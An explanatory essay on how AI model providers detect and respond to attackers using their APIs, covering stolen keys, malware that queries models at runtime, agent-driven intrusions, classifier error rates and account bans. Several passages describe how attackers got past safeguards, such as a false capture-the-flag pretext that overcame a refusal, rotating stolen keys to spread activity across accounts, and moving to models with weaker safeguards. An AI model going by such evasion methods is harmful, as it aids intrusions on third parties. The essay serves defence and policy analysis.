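# How AI model providers should respond when an attacker is using their API

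## What an attack through a model API looks like to the provider

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their language models this way. A customer's software sends text to the company, which runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer, usually within seconds. Customers use these APIs to build products such as translation services and coding tools. Since 2025, investigators have also found attackers using them during break-ins, with requests coming from malware (malicious software) running on a victim's computer or from AI agents directed by an intruder.

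The company that runs the model (the provider) may discover that an attacker is using its API while the attack is still going on. It then has to choose a response, even if it chooses to carry on as before. What it should do depends a good deal on what it can see. It can read its entire exchange with the attacker and still not know whose computer is under attack.

### The parties

The account holder, who signed up with the provider and pays the bills, may be the attacker or an unrelated person or company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole an API key during one intrusion and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. It also describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic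 with that of the keys' owners. According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives the thief something to resell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover, since the activity appears under the owner's name.

An attacker's requests may reach the model through another company. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as directly, and Anthropic's *API overview* separates the cloud services that Anthropic operates from those that the cloud company operates. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company processes the data on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, so the records needed for an investigation may be with the cloud company rather than the model's developer. Resellers also buy access and sell it on. Some are legitimate businesses, but Anthropic found that others rotate through stolen keys until each one is used up. A reseller's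 many customers can look to the provider like one busy account, or like odd behaviour by dozens of unrelated accounts.

### Requests, keys and logs

A request is a structured message containing the name of a model, a limit on the length of the answer, and the conversation so far. The service is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software normally sends the full history every time, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. A newer feature, still in beta, lets Anthropic store a conversation for a few minutes.

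When a model works as an agent, in a loop with tools such as a command line, the provider receives something close to a running record of what it does. Anthropic's command-line tool, for example, runs in the customer's environment. The model's answer contains a command, and the customer's software executes it and sends the output back in the next request. The provider can therefore follow an intrusion command by command without access to the computer where it happens. But the record depends on the sender's honesty, because the customer's software decides what to include and can falsify earlier turns of the conversation.

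Each request carries an API key, a secret string that Anthropic's systems match to an organisation and a workspace. They also give every request a unique identifier. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells customers that usage counts against their organisation and project, and that revoking a key takes effect within a few seconds. Because a key identifies an account rather than a person, anyone who copies it can send requests that the provider cannot distinguish from the owner's by the key alone.

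By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days, about as long as the hacktivist's whole campaign lasted. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are automated filters that score text for signs of misuse.

Some customers, especially in regulated industries, cannot let a provider store their text. Providers offer them zero data retention, which means that neither prompts nor responses are stored once the answer has been returned. Filters still check each request as it passes, Anthropic keeps the filters' results, and it may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years. But the provider loses the ability to compare requests with one another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues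 that espionage and extortion campaigns can be detected only when classifiers can look across many requests. For that reason, since June 2026 the company has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos lines, unless it authorises an exception.

Both companies have since looked for a way around this trade-off. OpenAI has developed Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage or under encryption keys that the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with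 our customers* announced a similar arrangement, in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and flags go to their own reviewers.

These designs work well when a thief has copied a company's key, because the company wants the alert and has every reason to help. They work less well when the customer is the attacker. A category and a severity may be enough to justify suspending an account, but the provider can't identify the victim from them. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate severe risks, but it promises written notice in advance, so the customer would know beforehand.

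### Three kinds of live use

Attackers use models before an attack, to write phishing emails or debug their tools, and also while the attack is under way. The latter, called live use, takes three forms that look quite different to the provider. Malware can send requests on its own, an intruder can direct an agent that carries out the intrusion, or malware can use the API only to pass messages.

**Malware that sends its own requests.** The best-documented case is a program that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL and Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, calls LAMEHUG. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, treats the two names as one program and lists it as the first known malware to query a language model as part of its attack. A runtime query is a request like this, whose answer the attack then uses.

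CERT-UA's *UAC-0001cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) reports that in July 2025, Ukrainian executive bodies received emails with malware in the attachment. The emails came from a compromised account and were sent in the name of a ministry representative. Other versions of the malware were disguised as an AI image generator and ran in the background while the user tried to make pictures.

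Once running, the malware sends a fixed, plain-language task description to an openly available coding model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and answers requests to them. The model returns Windows commands, which the malware executes "blindly", as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) puts it, without checking what they do. The commands are meant to inventory the computer and copy the user's office documents, text files and PDFs into one folder. The malware then uploads what it has collected to a server the attackers control. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) links the operation with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google makes the same attribution without qualification.

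Hugging Face would have received a request for commands that list a computer's hardware and copy some documents. An administrator preparing a backup might send a similar request. Neither the stolen files nor any report on whether the commands had worked passed through the API. The request came from the victim's own computer, so its network address was a clue to the victim's identity, but the API key pointed to someone other than the attacker. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, counted 284 different Hugging Face keys across the samples, all from a collection of leaked credentials that had been around since 2023. The traffic could therefore appear to come from hundreds of unrelated users.

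The blind execution has another consequence. Whoever writes the answer decides what runs on the victim's computer.

PROMPTFLUX, which Google reported alongside PROMPTSTEAL, made obviously malicious requests but was an unfinished experiment that had no effect. The program carried a key to Google's Gemini model and was designed to ask Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would miss it. One version would have done this every hour. But the developer had disabled the self-updating function and capped the number of requests, and Google concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network. PROMPTSTEAL's requests were harder to recognize as malicious because they could pass for office work, even though they came from an espionage operation.

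Google also first spotted PROMPTFLUX outside Gemini's logs. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* reports that Google's researchers were scanning VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, for code that called Gemini. Scanning works because such malware has to contain its prompts and its means of access. But it also turns up many harmless files. When SentinelLABS searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for API keys to the main model providers, it found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 keys, and almost all of the files were harmless.

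A third program, QUIETVAULT, steals credentials. Google found that it also uses AI command-line tools already installed on the infected machine to search for more. Those requests presumably reach the provider under the victim's own login, so the account holder is also the victim.

**An intruder directing an agent** picks the targets and leaves much of the work to the agent: scanning, breaking in, moving between machines and sorting what it finds. The Chinese state-sponsored campaign covered in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* was run this way, as were most of the cyber cases in Anthropic's 2026 report. Requests usually come from the intruder's machines or from a proxy, so the provider learns little about the victim from the network address, though it can learn a great deal from the content of the requests. Anthropic identified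 more than 20 organisations among the targets of one Russian espionage actor. For the hacktivist, it counted 42 targets and found that the intruder had got into at least 14.

Attackers seem careless about what they reveal in these sessions. Google describes an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained an encryption key and the address of the group's command-and-control server (the machine that sends instructions to infected computers). Google used both against the wider campaign. But the provider may have little time to read the sessions. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers started with one token stolen from a developer, and about three hours later they controlled the victim's whole cloud environment.

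Malware can also use an API as a relay, leaving and collecting messages through its storage features, as the backdoor SesameOp did with OpenAI's. The model contributes nothing to the attack. Attackers do this because the traffic looks, on the victim's network, like ordinary use of a well-known AI service. Akamai, an internet security company, found a related disguise in malware that contacts a server through an address made to resemble a model API. Model providers receive none of that traffic, so they can't block it.

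### What stays out of sight

The provider cannot inspect the victim's machine in any of these cases. It sees a directory listing if the agent sends one back, and otherwise it has to guess what is there. It also cannot see the attacker's other tools, which may include other companies' models. The hacktivist used several of these to check findings. The provider can fairly easily identify the victim from many agent sessions, but a runtime query with fixed wording may contain nothing that identifies the victim.

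A model provider can read one conversation, but it cannot see where else a user's computer sends data or inspect the files on a server. An internet service provider can see which addresses a subscriber's computer contacts, when, and how much data moves, though encryption hides most of the content. If a machine is sending files to a criminal's server, the service provider can at least see where they are going. A web host sees less of the network but more of the content, because it has custody of the server and can examine stored files or copy a disk for the police.

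Anthropic compares itself with social media sites in its account of influence operations. A site usually first sees a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see it while the operators are still planning, then lose sight of it when it goes live. Cyberattacks fit that pattern only partly, since an agent may keep reporting back throughout the attack. The larger difference from all these businesses is that the model provider writes half of the exchange, so it can change the content of an attacker's commands as well as deliver or block them.

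### How common this is

Nobody has a good count. *AI Hacking Incidents*, an online ledger, listed 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which AI use was stated or credibly suspected. Its more telling figure is for cases where AI did attack work and did not merely assist a human:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
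| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 |

The ledger counts published reports rather than attacks, as its compilers acknowledge. Some of the growth may come from providers and security firms publishing more of what they find. The total also includes deepfake phone calls and similar frauds that have little to do with a model API. Only 57 of the 289 entries were reported by two or more independent publishers. Even so, a change in reporting habits alone is unlikely to explain a rise from none to 79 in two years, and a large provider should expect to face the decision repeatedly.

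The provider has four broad options. It can cut access by revoking the key or suspending the account. It can serve weaker answers, either by passing the request to a less capable model and telling the user (a visible fallback) or by making the answers worse without telling anyone (silent degradation). It can give answers it knows are false so that the attacker will rely on them. Or it can keep answering as before so that it can watch the operation and learn who is behind it and whom they are attacking.

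## How sure the provider must be, and whose account it is

With any of these responses, the provider can mistake an ordinary customer for an attacker. It can also correctly detect an attack but misidentify who is behind it, because the attacker is using somebody else's key. Better classifiers reduce false alarms, but they don't reveal whether the account holder sent the requests.

### How a flag becomes a finding

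Detection usually runs in stages. An automated classifier scores the text and flags any that scores above a threshold the provider has chosen. A person may then review the flagged session or account. Attribution, which means establishing who is behind the activity, comes last and often remains incomplete.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. A slower model, trained to apply OpenAI's policies, then assigns each response a threat category, if any applies, and blocks the high-risk ones. Accounts that reach a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a program that gives vetted security professionals fewer blocks and requires human review of automated flags by default. Amazon Bedrock does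 not yet support that review, so Anthropic restricts who can join through Bedrock.

The threshold determines which mistakes the provider makes more often. Anthropic builds what it calls a "safety margin" into the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which block many requests the company would prefer to allow so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A wide margin is reasonable when the worst outcome for a customer is one failed request. It is a poor basis for closing an account, but a provider can use the same flags for both decisions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it used the output of one monitor to route risky traffic to a less capable model, build a record on each account, and find cases for its investigators.

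### Why one request proves little

Even a classifier that interprets a prompt correctly may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the user is an attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an actor linked to China that asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system the actor had already compromised. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The actor then claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a competition in which contestants attack practice systems, and got useful help. It later used the same story for phishing and other parts of its campaign. Google points out that the prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant.

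The same problem affects ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to fix the code or from someone who has stolen it. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems, do much of what intruders do. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but a request contains at most the sender's word on either.

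Harmless text can also look malicious. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reports losing access after pasting job applicants' résumés into ChatGPT. The applicants were security testers, so the résumés contained phrases such as "exploit development". This is only the recruiter's account, but a classifier could easily make this mistake.

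A longer record makes it much easier to judge what an agent is being used for. OpenAI concluded from its work on GPT-5.3-Codex that the most serious cyber risks are best judged by whole operations or campaigns rather than single actions. For example, a session that starts as a supposed competition and ends with an airline's passenger records is no longer ambiguous. The provider can also check whether the systems in the session belong to real organisations, and perhaps ask those organisations whether they authorised a test.

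A longer request history helps much less with malware like PROMPTSTEAL, which repeats the same few requests. In such cases, the decisive evidence has to come from outside the API. If investigators find a prompt inside a malware sample, a request with that exact prompt becomes strong evidence of an infection, even if it looked innocent.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The detector will flag 95 malicious sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95 out of roughly 10,095, or 0.9%.

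In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is only 0.00001, so the false alarms swamp everything else. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would add just five correct flags. A second check does far more. Suppose that it catches 90% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions, and that its mistakes are independent of the detector's:

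| Stage | Attacks remaining | Harmless sessions remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | n/a |
| After the detector | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| After a third check like the second | about 77 | about 1 | 99% |

Each check also misses some attacks. After the last check, the provider is nearly always right when it acts, but it has missed 23 of the 100 attacks.

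The assumption most likely to fail is that the two checks make independent errors. Two classifiers that read the same text will tend to wrongly flag the same résumé. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the detector's false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain and precision would be 4%. A check that uses different evidence, such as a malware sample, a sudden change in how the customer uses the key, or a phone call to the customer, is much more useful than another reading of the conversation.

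*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. Almost all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate should be close to the flag rate, which is half the error rate assumed in the example. It would still mean 5,000 flags in 10 million exchanges. An intermediate version of the system sent about 10% of traffic from a classifier that uses little compute to a more accurate one. A provider could not suspend accounts at that rate, but it can send traffic to a second classifier that often because the extra check does not harm the customer.

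Cybersecurity is probably harder, because so much legitimate work resembles an attack. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor on deliberately difficult examples that experts had labelled. On users' prompts, recall was 77.8% and precision 37.1%; on the model's responses, they were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI had tuned the monitor to maximise recall at the expense of precision. Real traffic contains fewer dangerous requests but also far more obviously harmless ones, so precision there could be higher or lower. The monitor looks for risky content, so even a correct flag may be on the work of an authorised penetration tester.

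Test scores can hide all of this. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated test of how well language models spot employees who threaten their own company, gave two models the same F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 0.80. One wrongly flagged 2.1% of ordinary behaviour and escalated three people, while the other wrongly flagged 81.3% and escalated forty-one. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports results more usefully by calculating what precision would be if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful. A provider would need to repeat the calculation for much lower rates, because even 1% is a thousand times the share of attacks in the example above.

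The provider can also change the base rate by choosing where to look. If it checked 1,000 sessions that use keys found in working malware, and half were malicious, more than 99% of the sessions the same detector flagged would be malicious. The keys have to come from real malware, though, because almost all the files with embedded keys that SentinelLABS found were harmless.

### What waiting costs

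False alarms waste reviewers' time as well as causing unfair blocks. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 840 hours to clear the detector's flags in the example, but only about 15 to clear those left after the second check. OpenAI warns that false positives create a "needle-in-a-haystack" search that can delay the detection of real attackers.

The delay matters because some attacks are so fast. Besides the three-hour takeover of a cloud environment, Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who extracted over 2,100 sets of login tokens, from more than 40 corporate customers of one software company, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A provider with a two-day review queue would have caught up with that theft after it was over. The same queue would be quite useful against an attacker who keeps using one key for three weeks. (That is how long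 the attacker had the use of the key, and not necessarily how long Anthropic took to notice.)

The provider needs a first step that it can take within minutes, without waiting for a complete investigation, and can undo if the flag turns out to be wrong.

### When the account holder is another victim

The stolen-key cases in Anthropic's 2026 report show how misleading an account's activity can be about its owner. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe an identity platform, further attack a nonprofit they had already breached, and keep developing an online shop for stolen payment cards. Anyone who judged by this activity would have mistaken the key's owner for a professional criminal.

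The French-speaking hacktivist used a custom tool that searched public software containers for exposed API keys, tested them, and rotated the campaign's requests among the many that worked. Each key owner's account therefore carried only part of the month-long campaign. A detector that adds up suspicious activity account by account would have had much less evidence than one that could link requests across accounts.

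A third actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, moved from robbing hotel-booking and financial technology companies to attacking the AI industry. It tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's keys to several model providers. It then switched from its own keys to the stolen ones, using the vendor's own account to continue attacking the vendor, along with unrelated targets. From the same infrastructure, the actor targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. In all these cases the thieves took keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

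*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports, from research by the security company Symantec, that attackers who work through somebody else's model or key also avoid a provider's bans. Any ban falls on the owner of the model or key instead.

The owner of a stolen key may also be using it to run a customer-service system or a product that thousands of people use. If the provider revokes the key without warning, that system or product stops working. But if the key stays active, the owner pays the provider for the attacker's use and may later have to explain the attack to the people it targeted.

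The provider can stop the attack before deciding whether the API key's owner is guilty, because blocking malicious requests is right whether the owner or a thief sent them. If the provider can tell malicious requests from legitimate ones, it can block only the malicious ones. If it can't, it can revoke the key and help the owner replace it, which inconveniences an innocent customer but doesn't punish them. Closing the whole organisation's account is right only if the customer is the attacker or is knowingly helping the attacker.

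Shorter-lived keys would make the choice less painful. Anthropic now makes API keys expire after seven days for members of its verification program with "Defense" access. A copied key would be useless within a week, although a thief still inside the owner's network could presumably steal the next one. Anthropic has seen malware do this, collecting new login sessions from an infected machine as the owner resets the old ones. These members must stop using keys altogether by 15 December 2026, and Anthropic recommends a system in which software proves its identity to obtain temporary credentials.

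### OpenAI's rules for flagged API customers

OpenAI's current rules, in *Cybersecurity checks*, cover API models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to those models, and requests then return an error citing its cyber policy. The company concedes that it may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work.

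Who loses access depends partly on the customer. A business that serves many people can attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code that identifies the end user to OpenAI without giving a name. OpenAI may then revoke access for that user alone, after human review and warnings. If the business doesn't use identifiers, OpenAI may revoke access for the entire organisation.

Identifiers work well when the attacker is one user of a legitimate product, but they probably help much less when the attacker has stolen a key. The customer's software normally adds the identifier, while a thief sends requests from other software and can leave the identifier out or invent one. A customer who has done everything OpenAI recommends could therefore still lose access for the whole organisation. At best, the missing or unfamiliar identifiers will make the theft easier to spot.

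OpenAI runs an additional check on each request from customers with zero data retention. If a request looks suspicious, OpenAI may return an error for that request alone, sometimes partway through an answer. Repeated suspicious activity can still get the user or the organisation blocked, as it can for other customers.

Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake and need access back before a seven-day period ends have to contact support. Seven days is a long time for a company whose product depends on the API. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, they should supply the exact error message, the time, the request ID if they have it, and a short description of the task. This works for a researcher whose own request failed, but the owner of a stolen key may have none of these details for the requests that caused the trouble, because the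 thief received the responses.

In its checks for biology and chemistry, OpenAI may begin by holding back an answer while it runs more tests. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the threshold gets a warning email and usually has seven days before it loses access. But if OpenAI is highly confident that a particular end user has broken the rules, it blocks that user's identifier completely and currently cannot unblock it.

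### How much certainty each response needs

How certain a provider must be before making a particular response depends on the harm the response would prevent if the session is an attack (*B*) and the harm it would do if the session is innocent (*C*). Responding is better than doing nothing when the probability of an attack is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 100 times *C*, the provider should act at a probability of about 1%, which is roughly what a single flag is worth in the example. If they are equal, it needs 50%, slightly more than two checks provide. If a mistake would do 20 times as much harm as a correct response would prevent, it needs 95%. Nobody can measure *B* and *C* this precisely, but the rough sizes are often clear enough:

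| Response | Who bears a mistake | What can put it right | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one request, or visible fallback | The sender | Rephrasing or appealing | One automated flag |
| Temporarily revoking a key | The account holder and its customers | Restoring access or issuing a new key | Two independent signs, or one very strong one |
| Banning an organisation | The same people, for longer | An appeal | Human review, and evidence that the customer is responsible |
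| Silent degradation | A sender who relies on poor work | Little, unless the sender notices | Human review of the whole operation |
| False answers | The sender and anyone whose computer runs the answer | Possibly nothing | Near certainty about the attacker and about where the answer will take effect |
| Monitored service | The account holder and the attack's victims | A refund, but not the return of stolen data | Near certainty, and a way to limit the harm |

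A provider should need less evidence to revoke access temporarily when it can see theft in progress, because the benefit of blocking the attacker is large and shrinks by the hour. The provider can act on strong evidence, tell the account holder at once, and review the case while the block is in place. A week-long wait for an appeal would undermine this argument, because a mistaken block would then do the customer a lot of harm instead of a little.

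Bans are less reversible than they look. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, and only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, so they don't show how often bans are wrong. But about one appeal in ten succeeded, which is a good reason not to treat a ban as proof of guilt.

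A provider must be more certain that a customer is an attacker before secretly degrading its output or giving it false answers than before returning an error. A customer who gets an error knows that something is wrong and can complain, which gives the provider a chance to discover its mistake. If the provider quietly sabotages the code instead, the customer may blame the model or not notice until the code fails. The provider would then hear no complaint and might count the case as a success. Even when the provider is certain that a request from PROMPTSTEAL is malicious, a false answer may not be safe to run on the victim's computer.

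Monitored service is unusual because its main harm remains even when the provider is certain that the customer is an attacker. Third parties who had no say in the decision may lose their data while the provider learns about the attacker. If the flag is wrong, the provider has been watching an innocent customer.

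## Cutting off access

When a provider is confident it has found an attack, it usually cuts off access. It can block anything from a single key to thousands of accounts.

### From one request to a whole network

The mildest step, refusing a request, leaves access in place. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe filters on Anthropic's most capable models that block prohibited requests as they arrive, such as those for developing ransomware. The sender can try again with different wording. The other steps cut access for a key, a person, an organisation or a group of linked accounts:

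| Step | What stops | What the attacker may still have | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | One answer | The account and all its keys | Immediate and automatic |
| Revoking a key | Every program that uses the key | Other keys, perhaps on the same account | Seconds after the decision |
| Suspending a user | One person's use of an account or product | Accounts under other names | Fast, but often after a review |
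| Banning an organisation | All of its keys and users | Other organisations it has set up | Fast, but after a longer review |
| Blocking a network | All the accounts the provider has linked | Accounts it has missed, and other providers | Slow, because the links take time to establish |

Banning one organisation may not be enough. Anthropic found that the company behind a group of fraudulent dating apps had spread its use of Claude across a "fleet of throwaway organizations", and banned those organisations and the company's employees' accounts. Providers also try to stop banned customers from signing up again. In a case involving scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, OpenAI banned accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic may ask for proof of identity when an account shows signs of reselling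 access or operating from an unsupported country.

The largest network bans target illicit distillation, in which a company covertly trains its own model on another model's answers. OpenAI closes whole networks of accounts at once, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. If 1% of 10,000 weekly bans were mistaken, 100 innocent customers would lose access. Accounts may also look linked only because their owners bought access from the same reseller.

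### The argument for acting at once

The argument for immediate cut-off has four premises:

1. The attack depends on this provider's model.
2. The attacker cannot quickly replace the model.
3. Ending service will therefore reduce the harm.
4. A provider should not knowingly supply an attack.

Suppose attackers have written a single API key into malware that runs on 500 machines. Each machine requests new commands from the model once an hour, and the malware can do nothing without them. When the provider revokes the key, every machine's next request fails, and the provider doesn't need to know where the machines are. If the attackers need two days to deliver a new key, 24,000 requests will fail in the meantime. If they have no way to update the malware, it will stay on the machines but never get another command.

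How much revoking the key helps depends heavily on timing. PROMPTSTEAL, the document-stealing malware used against Ukraine, relied on just two prompts. If the 500 machines were running something similar and 400 had already received their answers, revoking the key would protect only the other 100.

### Does the attack depend on the model?

PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malware that called Gemini, is close to the one-key example. The version designed to rewrite itself every hour would have kept the same API key in each copy, so revoking that key would have stopped every copy from rewriting itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google disabled the "assets" associated with the activity, which presumably included the key.

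The malware PROMPTFLUX needed Gemini only to disguise itself. It also tried to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders, which required no model. A finished version could have kept spreading without Gemini, though antivirus software would have recognised it more easily. The malware could not yet compromise anyone's computer, so Google prevented a possible future attack. The case therefore doesn't show how well revoking access works during a real one.

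OpenAI acted much later against SesameOp, the backdoor that used its API to relay messages. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) reports that the company's incident responders found it in July 2025 while investigating intruders who had been in a network for several months. The malware used a hard-coded OpenAI key to collect encrypted commands from an account, ran them, and posted the encrypted results back. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled a key and an account that it believed the intruders had used. The account had never used any of OpenAI's models.

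The SesameOp malware depended on OpenAI's service, but the intruders could have used almost any online service that stores messages. They had also installed web shells, small programs that run commands on a server, inside the victim's network. Disabling the OpenAI account cut off one way of sending commands to the web shells, but somebody still had to find and remove them.

Many attackers need the model mainly for preparation. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about their activities to classify them. Of the account holders, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network). A ban stops a malware developer from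 getting more help, but it doesn't delete the malware already on the developer's computer.

The 54 were also more dangerous on average, with a risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. An immediate cut-off is therefore most useful against a minority of attackers, but probably the ones a provider should worry about most. That minority may be growing, since the researchers saw more low- and mid-skilled actors using Claude in live operations in the second half of the year.

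An attacker who relies heavily on the model during an intrusion may not need it to keep what they have gained. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials and backdoors so that their access would survive a victim's password changes, and that access would also survive a ban from Claude. The French-speaking hacktivist tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have reinfected the system. Without the model, these intruders could have continued by hand, although probably more slowly and against fewer victims at once.

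### How quickly can the attacker replace it?

In the example of the 500 machines, whether the attackers can get another key to the machines matters more than whether they have one. Suppose the malware carries ten keys and tries the next one whenever a request fails. Revoking the first key then causes 500 failed requests instead of 24,000, and each machine loses only a few seconds. But all ten keys are in the program, so an investigator who has a copy can extract them and the provider can revoke them together. A provider could do the same with the 284 keys that SentinelLABS found across PROMPTSTEAL samples. If the malware instead downloads fresh keys from the attackers' server, the provider has no complete list and must find each key as it comes into use.

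An attack may not use a shared key. QUIETVAULT, the credential stealer that uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine, would presumably use 500 different logins on 500 machines, all belonging to victims. The provider would have to either block the malicious requests by their content or suspend all 500 victims' accounts.

The attackers could also write the malware to switch to another company's model when the first provider cuts off access. The second provider would then have to discover the attack itself unless someone warned it. An intruder directing an agent can switch even more easily, because the key is on the intruder's own computer and the intruder's software can send the full conversation to a different model. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. These records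 would give a replacement model much of what it needed to resume the work, though it might refuse or do the work badly.

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider that could cut off access. The PROMPTSTEAL malware used one, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, through Hugging Face. Hugging Face could revoke the keys, but it couldn't stop the attackers from running the same model on a rented server. Running it on the victims' machines would be harder. Its 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, or 16 gigabytes if compressed to four bits, which is a lot to download unnoticed onto 500 office computers. A rented server is more practical, but the attackers have to pay for it, and the malware's traffic no longer goes to a well-known AI service. Defenders who find the server's address can block it.

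The best figures on displacement, when a blocked attacker moves to another account, key, model or provider, come from distillation. Operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, so closing one account would have reduced traffic by about 0.03% on average. Anthropic gives no figures for traffic before and after the switch, so it is unclear how much the ban slowed the campaign.

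Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days. It also tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the attempt. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards, and Zhipu got some of what it wanted from those.

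Some of this switching is automatic. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillers' systems that change to another route when a provider blocks one. These distillers are well-funded companies that need millions of answers, so they have good reason to prepare thousands of accounts. A small criminal group may have fewer spare accounts, but it also needs far fewer answers.

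Smaller operators do come back or spread their activity across accounts or providers. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda campaign that was using OpenAI's models again, along with other companies' AI tools, a year after OpenAI had exposed it. OpenAI (2025) also traced several ChatGPT accounts to one Russian-speaking malware developer, so banning any one of them would have left the others open. A provider notices attackers who return to it but seldom those who give up or go elsewhere, so these cases can't show what share of bans lead to displacement.

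### Does ending service reduce the harm?

Providers publish a lot about whom they ban but seldom measure how much harm the bans prevent, which is difficult to do. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two clusters of banned accounts, probably from China. In August, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* covered accounts promoting a supposed expert community based in Israel, which appeared to have reached relatively small audiences. Both reports concern propaganda rather than break-ins, but the harm prevented by banning a hacker would be just as hard to measure.

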